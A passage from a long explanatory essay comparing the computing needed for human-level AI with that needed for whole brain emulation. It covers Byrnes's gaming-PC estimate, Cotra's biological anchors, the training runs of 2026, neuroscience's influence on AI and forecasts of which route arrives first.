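Many claims of energy savings come from counting spikes rather than measuring a chip's energy use. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) makes such an estimate and describes its limits. On digital chips, updating the neurons' internal state can use more energy than the spikes do, and that energy use doesn't fall when neurons fire less often. Moving data on and off the chip can also cancel the savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 ran a small spiking network on far less energy than the 15 to 18 joules a GPU needed. But loading the network onto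 the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as loading it onto the GPU.

AI may still move towards this kind of hardware. Many large language models already use only some of their parameters for each word, and Scholze and colleagues argue that GPUs handle this badly. But there is no evidence yet that neuromorphic chips could train a leading model.

### Hinton's argument about analogue computers

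Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that very low-power computers may be unable to copy their learned weights to one another. His 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* points out that digital computers use a lot of energy to make every chip behave identically, so that any of them can run the same program. An analogue machine could save most of that energy by storing weights as electrical conductances, using currents to do the sums, and learning to work with its own slightly irregular parts. But its weights would be useless in another machine, whose irregularities are different. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

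The knowledge can still pass to another machine through a slow process called distillation, in which the first machine answers many questions and the second learns to give the same answers. In talks in 2023, Hinton contrasted this with the way thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then pool the changes to their weights directly.

Hinton regards the brain as a mortal computer, meaning that one person's synapse strengths work only with that person's neurons. Loading those strengths into a generic model would therefore not be enough for uploading. The scan would also have to show how each neuron behaves, which nobody yet knows how to read from dead tissue. If a scan could show this, the digital emulation would no longer be mortal, because any suitable computer could run the stored numbers, but it would use more energy than the brain does.

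Moving the emulation to analogue chips to save power would bring the problem back. Engineers would have to tune the copy to each chip, and anything the person learned afterwards would be fitted to that chip alone, making backups difficult. The problem might be manageable, since Sandberg and Bostrom require only that a copy's errors stay below the brain's own noise, and engineers can measure a chip's irregularities and correct for them. The problem doesn't affect the systems in the table above, which are all digital.

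Distillation would be a poor way to upload anyone. It would produce only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and it would have to learn from a person's output of 10 bits per second.

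## How much computing does human-level AI need if the brain is the guide?

An emulation has to reproduce one person's brain, so most of its hardware stores that person's synapses. Human-level AI only has to think as well as a person, so the brain can serve as a rough guide to how much computing is enough. Training an AI usually takes far more computing than running the finished system. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017, played 4.9 million games against itself during training, as Carlsmith notes. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

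### One chip for one brain

Carlsmith's best guess is that running a system that matches the human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When he published it in 2020, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 did roughly 10¹⁴, so matching the brain would have taken ten of them. One H100 now does about 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers and twice as much on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, which is enough to run 700,000 brains, counting only FLOP/s.

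However, arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well a chip runs a real model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many AI agents as the older H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says the estimate also depends on a chip's memory and how fast it can move data. When Epoch AI checked its estimate against one real model, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

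Language models show the same imbalance. A model does about two FLOP per active parameter for each word fragment it writes. With a trillion active parameters and ten fragments a second, which is faster than people talk, it would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's figure. But a trillion parameters take up a terabyte at one byte each, so just storing them would take at least 13 H100s. Developers spread the cost of the chips by serving many users at once.

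### Byrnes's gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks far less hardware would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he means an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people already know how to build it and have spent about three years making it efficient.

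He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses and argues for the low end at every step:

1. He takes 10¹⁴ synapses, because he thinks the higher figure of 10¹⁵ comes partly from treating every neuron as a large cortical cell.
2. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and so puts the arrivals at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second.
3. He allows one FLOP per arrival.
4. He guesses that a program doing the neurons' job directly would need about a hundred times less computing than a program imitating the neurons.

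Byrnes admits he has no justification for the factor of a hundred, but he has good illustrations of the principle that simulating a machine in detail takes far more computing than doing its job directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers itself, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, but a programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful copy keep up on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Byrnes settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, and the RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³.

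Memory is the harder part of Byrnes's case, since the card holds 24 gigabytes and the brain's synapses could hold tens of terabytes or more. He argues that an adult has learned only about 10 gigabytes. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaling that up to the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits, or a little over 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and that rate is ten times the one at which Zheng and Meister think people take in information. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through everything the person knows about 100 times a second.

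People don't seem to search their memories so thoroughly. Someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from school, and then the resemblance is obvious. Byrnes concludes that most of what we know stays inactive until another thought points to it, which would further reduce the demand on memory.

He still has to explain why the brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store so little. He has a good explanation for vision. Each of the hundreds of thousands of small patches in the primary visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and reuse the result across the whole image. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no explanation as good for most of the rest.

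In 2024 Byrnes conceded that he had been too confident in his limit of 10 gigabytes. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes as compressed text and more if he also remembered how the pages looked. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would no longer fit on the card, but he has kept his original probabilities.

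### Objections to the gaming PC

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks a human-level AI would need about 1,000 GPUs, to hold its memory rather than to do its arithmetic. As Byrnes understands him, the brain may store information in a seemingly wasteful way because this saves computing, so compressing the information would mean more arithmetic to use it.

Byrnes tests Cannell's argument with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which stores its knowledge much more compactly than the brain. He estimates that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one step and learn from it. If a tenth of the cortex, running at 10¹³ FLOP/s, spends 0.3 seconds on a comparable thought, it uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. By these estimates, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much arithmetic, although Cannell's argument implies that the more compact system should use more. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody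 knows whether one step of GPT-3 does as much as a human thought.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also much less optimistic. When Byrnes wrote, their median estimate was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects they assumed no important new algorithms would appear.

He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. The leading AI companies have worked in roughly this way, and none of their largest models would fit in a gaming PC. But the hardware needed for any fixed level of ability shrinks quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

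Some people think that even Byrnes's estimate is too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes doubts this, since even a few operations on every pixel of live video would be too much for the chip. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the more persuasive point that chess once seemed to demand the full power of a human mind, yet a program can beat every human player with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, and Byrnes guesses that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters. It isn't clear how much of science could also be done with such small networks.

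### The biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. By this she meant AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford it. She based her estimates of the computing needed on biology, so people call them the biological anchors.

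The lowest is the lifetime anchor. A child takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to become a fully capable adult, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The highest estimate is the evolution anchor, which counts the computing of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, most of them tiny and doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s each, for about 10¹⁶ seconds. This comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the efficiency of a recent Nvidia chip, a training run of that size would use as much energy as the world now consumes in about 80 million years. Even 10⁴¹ FLOP might not be enough, because evolution may have been lucky, and we would not be here to ask if it had failed.

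| Anchor | What training has to match | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from trials that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with trials that last hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with trials that last weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, learning from long trials | 10% |
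| Evolution | All the computing done by animals' nervous systems | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The three horizon anchors rely on biology only for the size of the network. The number of trials comes from machine learning measurements of how much data a network needs as it grows. The horizon is how long the AI must act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but an AI learning to run a company might have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good. If training takes a trillion one-minute trials at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10¹⁵ × 60 × 10¹², or 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If each trial lasts a day, the total is about 9 × 10³¹ FLOP. Because the horizon matters so much, Cotra's anchors span many orders of magnitude.

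To turn these amounts into dates, she projected three trends. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and the computing needed for a given result to halve every two or three years as algorithms improved. She also expected the biggest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output. She estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

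### Why Cotra distrusted the lifetime anchor

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight even after multiplying it by about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She multiplied it because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. Neural networks need many more examples than a child does, and human-made devices generally take more energy to make and run than their living counterparts. She also thought the original figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was implausibly cheap. That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, someone should have built transformative AI already.

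In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes (2021) argues that nobody could have built human-level AI without knowing the brain's algorithm. If human intelligence rests on a learning method that is quite unlike today's neural networks but simple enough for people to discover and understand, he thinks training could plausibly cost less than $10 million once they had found it.

Byrnes also objects to the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith already estimated what a computer would have to do, so a further penalty for inefficient machines counts the inefficiency twice. Byrnes would even expect a saving, because some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round a loop to keep a rhythm, and a programmer can replace the whole circuit with a single line that computes a sine wave. This answers the energy comparison well, but it answers the point about examples only if the new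 algorithm learns as quickly as a person, which he asked readers to suppose.

Learning at that scale could also take a long time. Byrnes scales up from AlphaStar's two-week training run and estimates that 30 years of experience would take 140 days, but only if many processors can share the work as they did for AlphaStar. A commenter on his essay argued that many copies of the AI could learn different things at once and merge the results. Byrnes agreed that this would help, though some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

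The brain also has an oddly small ratio of training to use. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as the engineer's next year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio at several hundred million. One explanation is that a brain of our size would benefit from millions of years of learning, but our ancestors died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts it is the main reason.

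### The training runs of 2026

AI developers passed the lifetime anchor years ago. Epoch AI has estimated the computation used to train most well-known models, and the table converts its estimates into lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

| Model | Training, FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
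| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

xAI's Grok 4 was still the largest training run on Epoch AI's public list in September 2026, and Epoch finds that the computing used in the biggest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have published little about the newest models. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If each GPU had a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and averaged a third of that, the run used 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs therefore used roughly as much computing as 500 to 1,300 human lifetimes of learning, and the top of that range exceeds the lifetime anchor even with Cotra's penalty.

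Cotra's forecast of spending and hardware has held up very well. Her assumptions imply that $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is within 25% of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute.

A model trained on one lifetime's worth of computing was useful but well short of human-level. DeepSeek-V2, which a Chinese company released in May 2024, answered nearly four in five multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects. Its short programs worked about as often, and it solved most school arithmetic problems but only about half of a set of competition mathematics problems. It could not do a day's work on a software project by itself. Its knowledge was broader than any individual's, because it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. So 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2024, though it might be with the brain's.

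That result depends on the year, because the same amount of training computation now produces a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI used less computing to train it. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason and follow instructions. Grok 4 had the largest initial training of any model at the time, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

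OpenAI has since published measurements of how well its models predict text before post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the models' predictions barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must therefore have come from something other than bigger initial training runs.

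### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Language models had learned longer tasks better than she expected, so she thought training on short trials might be enough, which changed her view of which anchor mattered. She also now counted an AI that could automate AI research as transformative, because it could then bring about the rest of the transformation. She did not change her biological estimates.

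### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an AI use computing so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected AI to come from some method unknown in 2020, which would make an estimate of what 2020's methods required irrelevant. He also pointed out that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, as Cotra's did.

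Karnofsky replied the same month. He agreed that the anchors couldn't pinpoint a date, and said he used them mainly as a loose upper limit. If developers can reach human-level AI by scaling up known methods, the anchors give some idea of when they could afford it. If someone finds a better method first, AI comes sooner, so Yudkowsky's objection gives no reason to expect a later date. But the limit is reliable only if the higher anchors would be enough, and nobody can check that for 10³⁵ FLOP.

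Later developments support parts of both positions. Yudkowsky was right that a biological total doesn't fix what an AI can do. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP differ in ability from one another and from people, and GPT-5 beat a model that had more training. But the anchors assumed that more computing would bring more ability, and that assumption has held up far better than it would have if the amount of computing were irrelevant. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale". The systems that can now help solve open problems in mathematics were trained with hundreds of times more computing than the lifetime anchor, and 14 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

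### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The anchors take only numbers from the brain. Byrnes's estimate that human-level AI could run on a gaming PC depends on AI developers also copying the brain's methods, which they have done less than people often suppose.

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the best example of AI actually borrowing from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on the two types. Yann LeCun and his colleagues made such networks practical at the end of the 1980s by training them with backpropagation, an error-correcting procedure that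 real neurons almost certainly don't use. Their network also applied one set of weights across the whole image, which neurons can't do.

Reward learning had a more roundabout history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed its central method, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The program keeps a running estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation, and after every step it computes an error:

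δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the program raises its estimate for the old situation. Sutton and Barto drew on psychologists' theories of conditioning in animals, which describe behaviour, not brain cells.

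Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to appear, they fell quiet at the moment it was due. In the mid-1990s Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognized this pattern as δ, the reward prediction error in an equation that AI researchers had already developed. In 2020 another idea from AI helped explain these neurons. Researchers from DeepMind and Harvard found signs in mice that dopamine neurons track a range of possible rewards instead of just the average, as a newer type of AI program already did.

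Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, concluded in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to the study of the brain. Bernard Baars, a psychologist who proposed an influential theory of consciousness in the 1980s, says in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* that he learned a great deal from AI throughout his career because it was the only workable theoretical platform he had.

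Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were even less inspired by the brain. Researchers at Google introduced them in 2017 to translate between languages. Their main operation, attention, compares each word with the other words in a passage to determine which ones matter for interpreting it. The name comes from psychology, but the design caught on because GPUs could do the comparisons in parallel. Researchers then made the networks bigger. Sutton himself argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods that use more computing have always eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge, including ideas about how minds work.

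### The case for borrowing more

Anthony Zador and more than twenty co-authors, including LeCun, argued in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) that AI still lacks abilities that ordinary animals have. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as well as the real animal does. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language and reasoning in very little time, so they expect a machine with an animal's abilities to be much closer to human abilities than it would seem.

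Learning speed is probably the strongest argument for studying the brain. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by age 20, about a hundred thousand times fewer. This comparison leaves out what a child learns by seeing, touching and trying things, but language models still need far more text than people do.

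Adam Marblestone, who works on ways to speed up neuroscience research, thinks the brain's advantage may lie in what it learns to achieve. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, the measures of success that a learning system tries to improve, and that each trains a different part of the cortex. He uses Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing little, and a steering subsystem, which determines what counts as good or bad. If they are right, AI developers could learn a lot from the steering subsystem without mapping everything the cortex has learned.

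Other researchers are trying to copy the cortex more directly. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, started the Thousand Brains Project to build AI from his theory that each small column of the cortex learns its own models of whole objects from movement and sensory input. The project has working software, but its systems are far less capable than the leading language models.

Gershman's finding weakens the common argument that neuroscience will drive AI in future because it has done so in the past. It doesn't show that more borrowing from neuroscience would fail, since it covers a period when neuroscientists could record only a few cells at a time and had no complete wiring diagram of any brain larger than a worm's. Byrnes argues instead that language models lack something important. The summary *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives his view that they still have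 large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects without help. Those gaps have narrowed quickly, and the best models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

If Byrnes is right, however, there could already be far more hardware than a new algorithm needs when it arrives. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* discusses an old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power takes an unimpressive program to superintelligence within months. The scenario is speculative, but the hardware already exists. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest data centre could do that many runs in a month. Twenty such runs are equivalent to more than 400 human lifetimes of learning.

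## Which route arrives first, and does one speed the other?

In the 1990s it was reasonable to expect that someone would copy a brain before anyone could design a mind. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer who can make the new machine follow the old machine's basic instructions can run the program there without knowing how it works. Similarly, someone who could model each small part of a brain, and knew how the parts connected, could run the brain without understanding thought. Hanson supposed that designing AI from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people have faced. If so, computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think, and copying a brain would be the quickest way to get the software.

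Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal, which engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. In 2014 Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

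Hanson turned his idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy run by emulated people, whom he calls ems. The book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. In a talk on the book, Hanson, who once worked in AI, said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. They typically told him 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he expected ems within roughly a century.

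This forecasting method was weak because nobody can reliably say what fraction of an unknown distance they have travelled, and because the calculation assumes a constant speed. The blog Bayesian Investor called the claim that AI progress wasn't accelerating one of the weakest in the book. Leading AI researchers also had little faith in emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which 46% of people at conferences on general AI included emulation among their choices of the approaches that would contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

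### Forecasts of a human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) described four scenarios for the years up to 2063. In the one they thought most likely, people achieve emulation and use it fairly cooperatively. They were most uncertain about whether engineers could build tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, and whether the people developing emulation would cooperate or compete.

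Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the date. His program invented 100,000 possible futures, each in five steps:

1. It picked a level of detail at random, usually within a level or so of electrophysiology. This determined how much computing power an emulation would take.
2. It picked a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
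3. It projected computing power per dollar from historical data, with growth eventually levelling off, to find the year in which the budget would buy a big enough computer.
4. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin. Learning to scan a brain then took about 10 years, give or take 10. Learning to turn the scan into a working model was much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
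5. Emulation arrived once the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience were all ready.

Half of the successful futures reached emulation before 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. But in 20% of all the futures computers never became good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, 51% of the futures failed for this reason, though the successful ones came slightly sooner. He advised readers to treat the results with great caution, since most of the inputs were his own guesses. Alstott (2014) warned in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts covered only some of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that slow progress in one of the others could delay emulation.

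Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's simulated futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. That ranking now looks doubtful, because there are already computers with enough memory and processing power for a five-compartment model of a human brain. If that much detail is enough, scanning or neuroscience will come last. Sandberg thought the order would affect how much warning people got. If hardware came last, emulated animals would show what was coming, but if neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could follow decades in which the field seemed to make no progress.

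The most recent detailed forecast is from Schons, who thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could exist three to eight years from now, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), an article on Anton Arkhipov's work, is similarly hopeful about small animals but says only that human emulation might happen in our lifetime.

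| Forecast | Human emulation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before mid-century | Electrophysiology is detailed enough |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | By 2063 | Likeliest of four scenarios |
| Sandberg, 2014 | 50% chance before 2064 | Emulation happens at all |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | A small brain works first |

Schons's dates for both the mouse and the human are almost the same as those in the 2008 roadmap. Emulation has therefore kept roughly to its original schedule so far, which is unusual for such a speculative technology, but nobody has yet reached a milestone that would seriously test the schedule.

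### AI overtook the forecasts

AI has moved much faster than Hanson expected. The best models of December 2026 can finish day-long software tasks, have solved famous mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. No single system yet does the full range of human cognitive tasks as reliably as people do, so AI isn't human-level in the strict sense. But it is hard to believe that human-level AI is still centuries away, whereas no one has yet emulated even a fly's brain.

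When OpenAI's GPT-3 was in the news, Hanson still guessed that emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach human-level intelligence first (Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*). The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, judged emulation at best no more compelling than other far-fetched routes to superintelligence. By 2023 Sandberg himself was raising the question of timing, in a keynote titled "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" (Foresight Institute, *2023 WBE Workshop Report*, 2023).

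Daniel Eth, first author of the optimistic 2014 paper, later put the chance that emulation comes before any other kind of human-level AI at about 3%. He gave his reasons in a comment on a small play-money prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*. Traders there gave an upload a 38% chance by 2053 if no other human-level AI exists by then. Eth put the chance at about 2.5% under the same condition, so he had become pessimistic about emulation itself as well as about whether it would come first.

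On Metaculus, 434 forecasters give emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence (Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016)). A smaller group's median date for a full emulation of a human brain is November 2073, with a range shown of 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters agree far more about which route will come first than about when emulation will arrive.

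### The spillover argument

The people most worried about AI had another reason to doubt that uploads would come first. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a push towards emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying a brain, whatever chips it runs on. He thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude, distorted emulation. As *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* recounts, he also considered it the least safe of the main routes, partly because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

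Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Carl Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, pointed out that progress in any of these fields also speeds brain-like AI. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would mostly help AI developers, and that a typical research programme is much more likely to end up in that range.

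Byrnes supported the argument better in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. Among his examples is a circuit that the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s by repeatedly keeping and varying the designs that best told two tones apart. The final circuit included a few components with no wired connection to the output, yet it stopped working properly without them. Neurons evolved too, and they probably influence one another through many such obscure channels. Someone building brain-inspired AI can ignore any channel that isn't essential to learning, but someone copying a brain has to find every channel that affects behaviour. Eth adds that they also have to check every part of the copy. For emulation to arrive first, researchers would have to learn enough to confirm that each part was right before anyone else used the same knowledge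 to build a different kind of AI.

AI did pull ahead of emulation, as Bostrom and Salamon feared, but the cause they described, spillover from brain research, has contributed little so far. Today's leading models came from transformers, vast amounts of text and more computing power. None of them is known to use a method that researchers learned from a connectome. Gershman likewise concludes that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. The spillover argument assumes that AI developers are short of ideas that a partly understood brain could supply, and they may have been, but they found ideas elsewhere.

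Emulation research therefore probably has little effect on AI at present. A 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. The estimate is rough, and it could be far too low if Byrnes is right that the brain uses a simple learning method that today's AI lacks, because a team mapping the cortex might discover that method.

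Hanson considered the reverse effect, in which emulated researchers speed up AI. Some critics told him that the age of em would last only hours, because a million brilliant ems, each running a million times faster than a person, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Researcher Returns Diminish* that research output grows more like the square root of the number of researchers. That alone doesn't help him much, because the critics' example has 100 billion times the usual research effort. The square root of that is about 300,000, which would still fit three centuries of research into roughly eight hours. His better reply was about cost. A million ems at that speed would need as much computing as a trillion ems at normal speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before it could afford them. One reader has since commented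 that the post aged badly, which is a fair criticism of its timeline for AI but not of its point about cost.

### Which steps AI can speed up

So far AI has helped emulation more than the reverse. PATHFINDER sped up proofreading, and Lappalainen and colleagues used deep learning to fit their model of the fly's visual system. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly developed general AI could build emulations. With AI so far ahead of emulation, that now looks like the most plausible way for uploading to happen soon.

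Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If laboratory work took a fifth of the project's time, for example, software that instantly finished everything else would make the project only five times faster. He also notes that much of the skill comes from years of hands-on practice, that equipment is expensive and that working with human brain tissue raises ethical questions. Scientists might also discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels, rather than a few, to predict how a neuron behaves.

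The LessWrong memo asks how long emulation would take if a superintelligent AI did all the thinking. These steps would still be slow:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons in a dish for experiments | 1–3 months per batch | Cells mature at their own speed |
| Swelling, staining and imaging one cubic millimetre of brain | 2–5 days | Gels have to set and chemicals have to soak in |
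| Doing the same for all 1.2 million cubic millimetres | About a year with 16,000 fast microscopes | The number of microscopes and robots |
| One round of testing and improvement on mice | 2 months at best | Animals, surgery and chemistry |

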